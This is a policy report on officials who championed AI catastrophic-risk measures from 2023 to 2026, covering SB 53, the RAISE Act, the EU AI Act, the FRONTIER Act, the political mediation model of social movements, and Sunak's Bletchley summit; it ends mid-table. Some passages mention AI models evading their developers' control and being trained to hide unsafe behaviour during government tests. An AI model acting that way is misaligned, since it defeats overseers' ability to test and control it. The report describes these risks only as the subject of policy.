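# Legislative and executive champions of AI catastrophic-risk policy, 2023–2026

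## What a champion is and what the measures cover

Since 2023, governments and legislatures in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have begun to address the risk that one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could help cause mass death or very large-scale damage. Their responses include laws, bills, executive orders and an international summit. These measures are a small part of AI policy, and most politicians who talk about AI were not involved in them. A few elected officials and ministers wrote, negotiated or initiated them, and what each could achieve depended a good deal on the office they held. This report covers only those three jurisdictions and leaves out other countries, such as South Korea and Canada.

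### Catastrophic risk and the rest of AI policy

Catastrophic risk means the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. Each law sets its own threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, contains the definition that later American texts follow most closely. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page from an archive of AI laws, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

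- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a billion-dollar fall in the value of a company's shares and harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. They also exclude damage that builds up over many small events, however large the total, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

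New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), at first set a higher bar than California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives that bar as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Amendments in 2026 gave the act the same definition as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

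The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk. The definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it covers catastrophic risk as well as harms that no American frontier law would reach.

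Most AI policy concerns issues other than catastrophic risk. Bias laws cover automated decisions in areas such as employment and health care; Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known American example. Privacy rules govern personal data, and New Jersey's draft rules would require companies to tell consumers what data an automated profile uses and how to opt out. On copyright, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. Child-safety laws have lately focused on companion chatbots, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

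In all these fields, the harm is to particular people during ordinary use of a product, and the legal duty often falls on the business that deploys the system. A frontier measure instead places duties on the few companies that train the largest models, to prevent an event that has not happened. No injured constituents are therefore asking legislators to act, which may be partly why so few have.

Bills on frontier models and AI safety make up a small share of state AI legislation. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from 42 American states that could affect private AI companies. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9 percent of the bills in its chart, and AI safety, a separate category, for another 5.4 percent. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws between January and the start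 of July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. It found one narrow provision on frontier models, in Connecticut, and an Illinois frontier-model bill on its way to enactment. The governor of Illinois signed that bill within days, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names three states with frontier laws: California, New York and Illinois.

### The common parts of a frontier measure

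Frontier measures contain many of the same provisions, partly because drafters have borrowed from one another, though the provisions vary in strength. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws.

**A threshold** decides which companies the rules cover. It is usually based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model poses no such risk, and the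 Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Compute is a rough measure of danger and any threshold based on it soon becomes outdated, so SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definition.

**A published safety framework** is a document in which a company explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what level of capability would concern it, and how it would respond. SB 53 leaves most of the content to the company, but it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks its own framework violates state law.

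**Testing before release** means checking a model for dangerous capabilities while the developer can still hold it back. The AI Act requires evaluation that includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. SB 53 is weaker on testing. It requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release, but it prescribes no particular test and does not let the state stop the release.

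**Incident reports** are notices to a public authority that something has gone wrong, such as a loss of control that injures someone. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Act requires one "without undue delay".

In **outside audits**, an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework. Illinois was the first state to require them every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in 2028. California asks large developers only to describe how they use third parties.

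**Whistleblower protection** forbids companies from punishing employees who report a danger. SB 53's new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. Connecticut adopted this measure without the others.

**Penalties** are mostly fines. California allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

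The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, would go further than any of the state laws on several of these points. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenues above $50 million would face yearly audits. The very largest would also have to keep a licensed outside verifier who could access unredacted records at any time. Most fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one.

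### Who counts as a champion

A champion is an elected official or minister who has authored, negotiated or launched a measure on catastrophic AI risk. Someone who only voted for a measure or spoke in favor of it does not qualify. An author, called a sponsor in Congress, introduces a bill and manages its passage. A negotiator settles the text with other institutions, as a member of the European Parliament may do. A head of government launches a measure by calling a summit, founding an institute or signing an order.

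Voting for a bill commits a legislator to very little, so it is not enough to make someone a champion. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis (2025), the state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 votes to 0. In September it approved the amended bill by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a page from a bill-tracking service. Only three of the 40 senators had not voted yes in May, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the earlier version. LegiScan lists two Democratic sponsors for the bill, and its main author, Senator Scott Wiener, was responsible for carrying it from one vote to the next.

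A speech commits a politician to even less, since it leaves no text to amend or defeat. The test also excludes people without elected or ministerial office, however much they contributed. For example, the analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of the bill, but these organizations could not have introduced it themselves.

The test misses quiet help, such as a committee chair finding time for a hearing, and it counts the author of a bill that never passes the same as the author of a law. But it does identify the people whose departure would leave a measure with no one to advance it. They are few enough to list by name, which matters if a movement's influence on policy depends above all on how sympathetic officeholders are, as in the political mediation model.

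### What each office can do, and where others can block it

Every law or program must pass veto points, which are offices or stages where someone can stop it. The number and position of these points vary greatly with the office the champion holds.

A head of government can move fastest. A British prime minister can convene a summit or set up a new body inside a government department without a vote in Parliament, and an American president can direct federal agencies by executive order. Neither can create new legal duties for companies by those means alone. A prime minister needs an Act of Parliament, and a president can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, subject to review by the courts. These measures are also easy to undo, because a successor can close the body or revoke the order.

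A British minister runs a department and can fund research, open a public consultation and bring in a government bill, which normally passes if the government has a majority. The obstacles are mostly inside the government. The prime minister may prefer another priority or move the minister to another post, other departments may object, and the managers of parliamentary business may find no time for the bill. Members of Parliament without a government post (backbenchers) can introduce their own bills, but these seldom become law without ministers' support.

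In the EU, the power to propose laws belongs to the European Commission, the Union's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text. A rapporteur drafts the Parliament's position and negotiates for it, and so has great influence over wording but cannot start a law. The Parliament can reject the rapporteur's draft, and the Council can refuse what the Parliament wants. The three institutions do the final bargaining in meetings called trilogues. A&O Shearman (2026) describes how this worked for a set of amendments to the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council each adopted a position, technical rounds narrowed the differences, and the agreed text went back to both for endorsement. These amendments show that what a rapporteur achieves can be renegotiated within a few years. They became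 law in July 2026 and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are separate from the rules on systemic risk.

An American state legislator can introduce a bill without anyone's permission. The bill must then pass committees and a floor vote in both chambers before it reaches the governor, who can veto it or use the threat of a veto to bargain. New York has a formal process for such bargains called the chapter amendment, in which the legislature changes a law shortly after the governor signs it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but the changes she had negotiated did not become law until March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

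Members of Congress have the widest reach but probably the lowest chance of success. Any member can introduce a bill, which goes first to one or more committees. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. If the chair schedules neither, the bill lapses when the two-year Congress ends, and nobody has to vote against it or give a reason. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee by petition, but few petitions succeed. A bill that passes the House usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate, and then the president's signature.

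The FRONTIER Act is at the first of these stages. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

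### Preemption

State champions also face the risk of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter, including laws already passed. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, distinguish two main kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer this, either because federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state rules, or because state and federal law conflict. They conflict when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

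The FRONTIER Act would expressly bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. In its summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The Act would leave in place state laws that protect minors, govern how businesses use AI, or apply to everyone. It would thus roughly reserve catastrophic risk for the federal government and leave the rest of AI policy open to the states.

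Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies with national markets need one set of rules and that federal agencies have more expertise. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters. For catastrophic risk, much depends on what replaces the state laws. A strong federal law could protect more people than three state laws do, but a ban on state action alone would leave nothing in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. It also overrides any rule on the same subject that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

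A president's power to achieve the same result without Congress is disputed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The argument looks sound for presidents acting alone, since an order to sue only begins a court case. It is less secure for agencies, because a federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress has authorized the agency to issue it. Pressure on states may work even without legal force. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 at the same point a year earlier, but saw no simple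 pattern by party or broadband funding that would tie the drop to the order.

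## The political mediation model

The political mediation model is a sociological theory of when people outside government can win officials' support. A bill that must get past a committee chair, two chambers and a governor needs that support at every stage. The sociologist Edwin Amenta and several co-authors developed the best-known version of the model, largely by studying the American movement for old-age pensions in the 1930s and 1940s. An early statement is *A Hero for the Aged?*, a 1992 article by Amenta, Bruce Carruthers and Yvonne Zylan.

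The theory is about challengers, which Amenta and Young (1999) define in *Democratic States and Social Movements* as politically disadvantaged groups engaged in sustained collective action to secure their claims. Challengers may march or practice civil disobedience, but they may also lobby, sue or hold press conferences. Business and professional associations are not challengers because they already have an established place in politics.

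### What mediation means

A social movement cannot pass a law itself, however large it is. Legislators, executives, administrators and judges make the decision, and all of them are under other pressures as well. The simplest theory of movements, that large ones win, leaves these decision-makers out. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of research in the field, compares that theory to collecting money for a pizza, where everyone gets to eat once enough people contribute.

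Mobilization, the gathering of members, money and other resources, therefore affects policy only indirectly, by changing what officials expect to gain or lose by helping. A legislator may see a chance to win a bloc of voters or a risk of losing their seat, and an agency head may see new support for the agency's work. The official then uses the powers of the office on the movement's behalf. This step is the "mediation" in the model's name, and if no official sees a reason to take it, even a large movement may get nothing.

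Tactics that help a movement grow can also hurt it with officials. The Townsend Plan, the leading pension organization of the 1930s, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 by promising $200 a month to the elderly, but it could not present coherent testimony to Congress. When its allies later proposed a bill with more modest pensions, opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against the bill.

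### The conditions

For a movement to influence policy, the political system has to be open enough for officials to fear or want the votes of the people concerned. Many American states in the 1930s failed to meet this condition, for one of two reasons. In the eleven states of the former Confederacy, poll taxes, literacy tests, white-only primaries and violence kept African Americans and many poor whites from voting. Elsewhere, mostly in the Northeast and Midwest, some parties held power through patronage, rewarding individual supporters with jobs and favors. Their leaders avoided programs that paid everyone who qualified, because these used up money that could have gone to loyalists. Amenta and Elliott (2019), in *What Drives Progressive Policy?*, expect movements to have little influence in either setting.

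Even in an open system, the division of powers tends to work against challengers, because each additional veto point makes it easier to block change. Amenta and Young point out that groups with established influence usually need only to block change, whereas challengers usually need a new law, program or agency.

Which party holds power matters because a sympathetic majority can outvote its opponents and may already share many of the movement's goals. In the pension research, a sympathetic state government meant one where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

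The relevant agency also matters because its officials can draft proposals, lobby for them and supply information. They tend to do so when a proposal fits the agency's mission, and they need real authority and experience to be effective. The pension researchers therefore looked for states whose labor commissioners had long had the power to make rules.

The last condition is how assertive the movement is. Assertive action threatens officials with the loss of something they value, usually their position. It includes campaigning against opponents, running candidates, and using ballot initiatives to take a decision away from the legislature. Assertiveness replaces an older distinction between disruptive and conventional tactics. An orderly campaign to unseat a legislator is more assertive than a sit-in because, as Amenta and colleagues observe, politicians fear losing an election much more than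 they fear protesters occupying their offices.

### The grid of predictions

The model's central prediction is that the action a movement needs depends on its political context. *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* (Amenta, Halfmann and Young 1999) argues that mobilization and limited protest bring gains in favorable political circumstances, while less favorable ones call for more assertive action. Its study of pension politics in California found that the Townsend movement's impact varied as the model predicts. The grid below assumes that the movement is already well organized.

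| Political context | Limited action, such as petitions or symbolic protest | Assertive action, such as election campaigns or ballot initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Open system, sympathetic government and supportive, capable agency | Gains likely | Gains likely, possibly far-reaching ones |
| Open system, with only one of these allies | Versions of the model differ | Gains likely |
| Open system, with neither ally | Little or no gain | Gains possible |
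| Closed or patronage-based system | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |

The versions differ on how much help a movement needs from inside government. In the formula that Amenta and Elliott take from earlier work, a mobilized movement in an open system needs only one of three things: a sympathetic government, a strong agency or assertive action. The 2010 review has a stricter version, in which limited protest should be enough when both the government and the agency are supportive, but more assertive action is needed when either is not.

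Far-reaching gains need several favorable conditions at once. For a national movement in the United States, Amenta and colleagues list five:

- a favorable partisan balance
- an issue that is already on the agenda
- strong organization and mobilization
- credible arguments aimed at both elites and the public
- plausible assertive action, such as helping friends and punishing opponents at elections

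Smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or improving an existing program, seem to require far fewer conditions. The sociologist Marco Giugni has proposed a stricter model, in which a movement changes policy only if it has both allies in power and public support. In that model, assertive action cannot make up for a hostile government.

### Levels of gain

A movement can change policy even if its own bill fails. The Townsend Plan would have paid $200 a month to nearly everyone over 60 who did not work. Congress never enacted the plan, but in 1935 it passed the Social Security Act, which created two programs for the elderly. The movement failed if only its own program counts. In a chapter of *How Social Movements Matter*, edited by Giugni, McAdam and Tilly (1999), Amenta and Young instead propose judging a movement by the collective benefits it won for the people it claimed to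 represent, including those who never joined. By that standard, the Townsend movement was among the most influential in American history if it helped bring about the Social Security Act.

A movement can make gains at four stages of lawmaking: putting its issue on the agenda, shaping the content of a bill, winning votes for its passage, and securing its enforcement. Research finds that protest has the most influence on the agenda. Later stages depend more on bargaining and detailed knowledge of the law, and the methods that attract members and publicity may be of little use there.

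Gains also differ in how long they last. A one-time decision may bring no further benefits. In 1936, for example, veterans of the First World War won early payment of a bonus due in 1945, which did nothing for the veterans of later wars. A continuing program provides benefits until someone repeals or weakens it. The largest gains, such as the right to vote, give a group lasting influence over later decisions. Movements can also gain influence when their own people win office or receive government posts. Official recognition of an organization is worth less, because a legislature can praise a group without giving its members anything.

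Some campaigns leave the group they represent worse off. In California's 1934 election for governor, the Townsend movement opposed Upton Sinclair, who promised pensions of $50 a month but would not endorse the Townsend Plan. The movement preferred Frank Merriam, a conservative Republican who endorsed the plan and understood that his endorsement committed him to nothing. Amenta and Young suggest that this choice may have reduced benefits for elderly Californians, though they do not test the claim.

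### The pension study

The fullest test of the model is *Age for Leisure?* by Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005). It covers a period when a large movement, the Townsend Plan, faced very different state governments. By early 1936 the Townsend Plan had about 1.5 million members in some 8,000 local clubs. The main public support for the elderly was Old Age Assistance, in which the federal government matched state spending. States set their own benefits, which varied widely.

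The study examined two outcomes. The first was the generosity of Old Age Assistance in the 48 states between 1936 and 1949. The researchers measured how far each state's average payment was above or below the level predicted by its income per person and share of elderly residents, so that states would not count as generous just for being rich. They classed 13 states as generous. The second outcome was a 1939 Senate vote on pensions of $40 a month, about twice the average payment at the time. The bill failed, but the vote shows which senators supported it.

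To measure the movement, the researchers scored each state by the presence of Townsend clubs and treated ballot initiatives to raise pensions as assertive action. They controlled for other influences, notably public opinion, which they measured with a 1938 Gallup poll question about how much a single person's pension should be. They used regression to estimate the separate effect of each factor across states and years, and qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that went with generous pensions.

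Both methods showed that the movement directly influenced the outcomes, and both supported the mediation model. Spending on old-age programs was significantly higher where legislators endorsed by the movement held office, and senators' votes on the 1939 bill depended partly on the movement's electoral action. Public opinion also had a significant positive effect on the programs' generosity.

Amenta and Elliott later replicated the combination analysis and got mostly the same results. They then added public opinion and examined the start and end of the period separately. For 1936–1938 they found four combinations of conditions that led to generous pensions, all of which required an open political system. A strong agency was enough in states such as Massachusetts and Nevada, where the movement took little assertive action. A strong agency with a Democratic government was enough in Idaho, Utah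 and Washington. The other two combinations occurred in states without lasting Democratic control, where the movement took assertive action and had either many Townsend clubs, as in California and Oregon, among others, or favorable public opinion, in Minnesota.

Together the four combinations accounted for 81 percent of the generosity in the data, with a consistency score of 0.91 out of 1, meaning states that fit a combination nearly always had generous pensions. About half of the states explained reached generous pensions through government and half through the movement.

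These results support one part of the grid better than the other. As the model predicts, assertive movements won generous pensions in states without sympathetic governments. But in the states with strong agencies or Democratic governments, neither combination included a mobilized movement. This fits the idea that sympathetic officials need little pushing, but it does not show that mild pressure made any difference. Some states also fit the model poorly. Kansas had generous pensions without any of the measured causes, and Colorado was counted among the states with little assertive action even though a ballot initiative had created its pension. The early measure of assertiveness counted only members of Congress elected with Townsend support.

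The movement mattered more for keeping benefits high. Of the 17 states with generous pensions at the start, six no longer had them by 1947–1949. Every combination of conditions that linked early generosity to later generosity included a mobilized movement. Without one, a program could lose value even if nobody repealed it, for example if payments did not keep up with prices.

Evidence from other movements is broader but tests the model less closely. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles on 54 movements or movement organizations. In 50 of the 54 cases, the movement had at least one positive effect, and in 47 of those 50 the size of the effect depended on something else, most often partisan context (18 cases). This is good evidence against the view that a movement's size alone determines whether it wins. But the count includes any factor that changed a movement's effect, such as the choice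 of tactics or the stage of the legislative process, so it is a much weaker test of the particular predictions in the grid.

### Criticisms and replies

Public opinion is one alternative explanation. In a chapter of the book edited by Giugni and colleagues, the sociologist Paul Burstein argues that legislators care most about re-election and so follow the majority on issues that voters feel strongly about. They could lose their seats by siding with an organized minority. On these issues, a movement can succeed only by changing what the majority wants or how much it cares. Organized groups have more room to influence policy directly on issues that the public mostly ignores. Burstein cites research on subjects including equal employment law and the Vietnam War, in which public opinion affected Congress far more than organizations did.

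The pension study is a partial answer, because it found an effect of the movement after controlling for opinion. Amenta and Elliott also found no evidence that public opinion and an open system were enough on their own to produce generous pensions. But their measure of opinion was weak. The Gallup poll had about 3,000 respondents, an average of roughly 60 per state, and politicians at the time had no state-by-state results to follow. Some of the movement's apparent effect could therefore still be the effect of opinion. The two theories also overlap, since in both of them officials act on what they expect voters to do. They disagree mainly about whether an organized minority can change that expectation when the majority is paying attention.

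The model also risks circular reasoning, because if researchers call officials sympathetic for passing the movement's bill, no case could count against the model. The pension studies avoid this by using measures that do not depend on pension policy, such as party control and the powers of labor commissioners. But party control is a crude guide to what individual officials want. Southern Democrats, for example, had conservative records on national social policy. Judging whether a single official is sympathetic requires evidence from before the decision, and Merriam's endorsement shows that a public statement may not be enough.

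In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb similarly complains that studies across the field often show that movements and policy changes go together without explaining how one led to the other. The mediation model does propose a mechanism, but state-level statistics cannot show that a particular legislator changed position out of fear of losing a seat. Researchers need letters, memoirs, testimony and successive drafts of bills to show that. Kolb also notes that studies measure success so differently that their results are hard to combine. For example, two studies of equal employment law reached different conclusions about whether protest had worked, but one counted the sponsors of bills and the other scored how comprehensive the bills were.

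The most serious limit is that the evidence comes mainly from mass movements, as Amenta and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 54 cases in their review, 31 concerned five prominent American movements: labor, Black civil rights, feminism, nativism and environmentalism. Only 3 of 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements found weak or no influence, compared with 13 of 30 analyses of all other movements that found weak, no or negative influence. Researchers also tend to study strong and successful movements, so the true record of small ones may be worse.

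The pension movement was unusual even among large movements because it had clubs across the country and represented the elderly, whom the public viewed with sympathy. A small organization can make the same arguments to officials but has few votes to threaten them with. The review cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who argues that advocacy groups with a Washington office and members only on paper often lack influence because Congress represents local districts. The pension studies measured clubs, endorsements and ballot initiatives, and do not show whether money or expertise can replace members.

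## Rishi Sunak's summit and the AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024, made catastrophic AI risk a subject of international diplomacy without passing a law. In 2023 he set up a government team to test frontier models, hosted the first global summit on AI safety and turned the team into a permanent institute. The people who seem to have influenced him most ran AI companies, and he faced no mass movement like the one behind the Townsend Plan.

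*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of British AI policy, describes an earlier "pro-innovation" strategy under which existing regulators oversaw particular uses of AI lightly and did not regulate the underlying technology. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised doubts about whether that was enough.

### The Downing Street meeting and the taskforce

On May 24, 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

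Accounts differ on who raised the subject. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the podcast Tools and Weapons, Sunak recalled that the three men came to warn him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders had to meet. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

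Sunak was speaking three years later, as an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, and he probably overstates how decisive the meeting was, because his government had already set up a taskforce on the most capable models a month before it. But in both accounts, he was worried because the developers themselves were worried.

The government first called this team the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. It based the team on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit, gave it £100 million in initial funding, and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead it. At the May meeting, the three companies agreed to let the taskforce test their models before release. Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", but TIME reports that his staff were still working out what that meant.

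The government asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then want the same. Officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request. They still worried that companies could watch the tests and train models to hide unsafe behavior, and the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. Because no law required the companies to give access, officials concluded that staying on good terms with them mattered more than pressing them.

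### The decision not to legislate

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the least likely but most extreme case, humanity could lose control of it completely. He published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services, but told people not to lose sleep over the most extreme ones. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, arguing that companies should not be left "marking their own homework".

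Sunak ruled out early regulation because his government had a presumption in favor of innovation and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. In 2026 he gave a further reason on the podcast Tools and Weapons, saying that the AI Safety Institute was "not a regulator" and that companies trusted it with their models because its staff would not use the results against them. He contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which in his view imposed hundreds of pages of rules too early. The choice was largely his own, since his party had a majority in the House of Commons.

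The CBI, Britain's main business lobby, welcomed the decision and asked for equal attention to the AI that firms were already adopting (CBI, 2023). In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill (2023) thought that waiting would help the government keep up with a fast-moving technology. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed, arguing in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that Sunak was ignoring years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

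Mittelstadt's point is strongest for harms such as bias, which researchers had studied for years. Much less was known about whether future models could help build a weapon. But that uncertainty was a poor reason to reject a narrow law requiring companies to submit models for testing, since testing was how the government planned to learn. Sunak has since moved toward that position. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws, Sunak said that developers of such systems should submit them to an independent expert body, and that governments probably could not go on handling each case ad hoc. He called for "guidelines, guardrails" but did not specifically ask for a statute.

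### What was agreed at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking site of the Second World War. Some officials had doubted they could organize it in six months. Sunak's advisers toured capitals and company headquarters to win support, and President Biden agreed to send Vice President Kamala Harris. Sunak also consulted Biden and senior American officials about China, and decided to invite it on the grounds that any worldwide effort would need it. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that China did not attend the second day, when Sunak met a smaller group of countries "with shared values".

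On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), recognizes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and assigns developers an especially strong responsibility for safety. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in response, but accepted that these policies could differ by country.

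On the second day, ten governments, the EU and ten companies endorsed a statement on testing. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. In 2026 he recalled it as a promise by companies to share their models with government institutes before deployment. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker than either description. The participants acknowledged that testing should happen before and after release, and governments said they would "plan" to invest in it and share results. No company committed to sharing any particular model. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, pointed out that Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed from the one he had announced in June.

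According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet provided access for it.

The countries also agreed to support an international scientific report on frontier AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it.

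Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had a smaller part in these events than Sunak. She was on maternity leave during the May meeting, so Chloe Smith attended in her place. Donelan opened the summit, and her department was responsible for the new institute. Her emphasis differed from Sunak's. At a reception the evening before the summit, she told technology executives that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's benefits, which could happen if the government frightened people too much. Her best claim to be a champion in her own right is that she represented Britain as co-host of the follow-up summit in Seoul.

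### From taskforce to institute

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley as the taskforce's permanent successor. It tested whether models could assist biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their creators' control. TIME reported that the institute had £100 million in public funding and a budget about ten times that of the American institute founded at the same time. It recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models. Those it tested before release included Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

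The institute could not make a company delay or change a model, and it had no power to impose decisions on governments either, according to a commentary by CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. It often kept its findings secret for security and commercial reasons and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether its tests made any model safer. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

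### The Seoul agreements

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024. It produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most detailed promises of the summit series. Sixteen companies made the commitments at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and others joined later.

Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy that model. The companies described these commitments as voluntary. Each set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate",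 and could revise its approach if it publicly explained why.

The governments' agreements at Seoul were more tentative. Ministers recognized that severe risks could come from models that helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evaded human oversight. They aimed to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the French summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains both the ministers' statement and a shorter declaration by national leaders. China took part in the talks but did not sign either.

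| Agreement | Who agreed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Shared recognition of frontier risks; cooperation on science and policy |
| Safety testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Support for testing before and after release |
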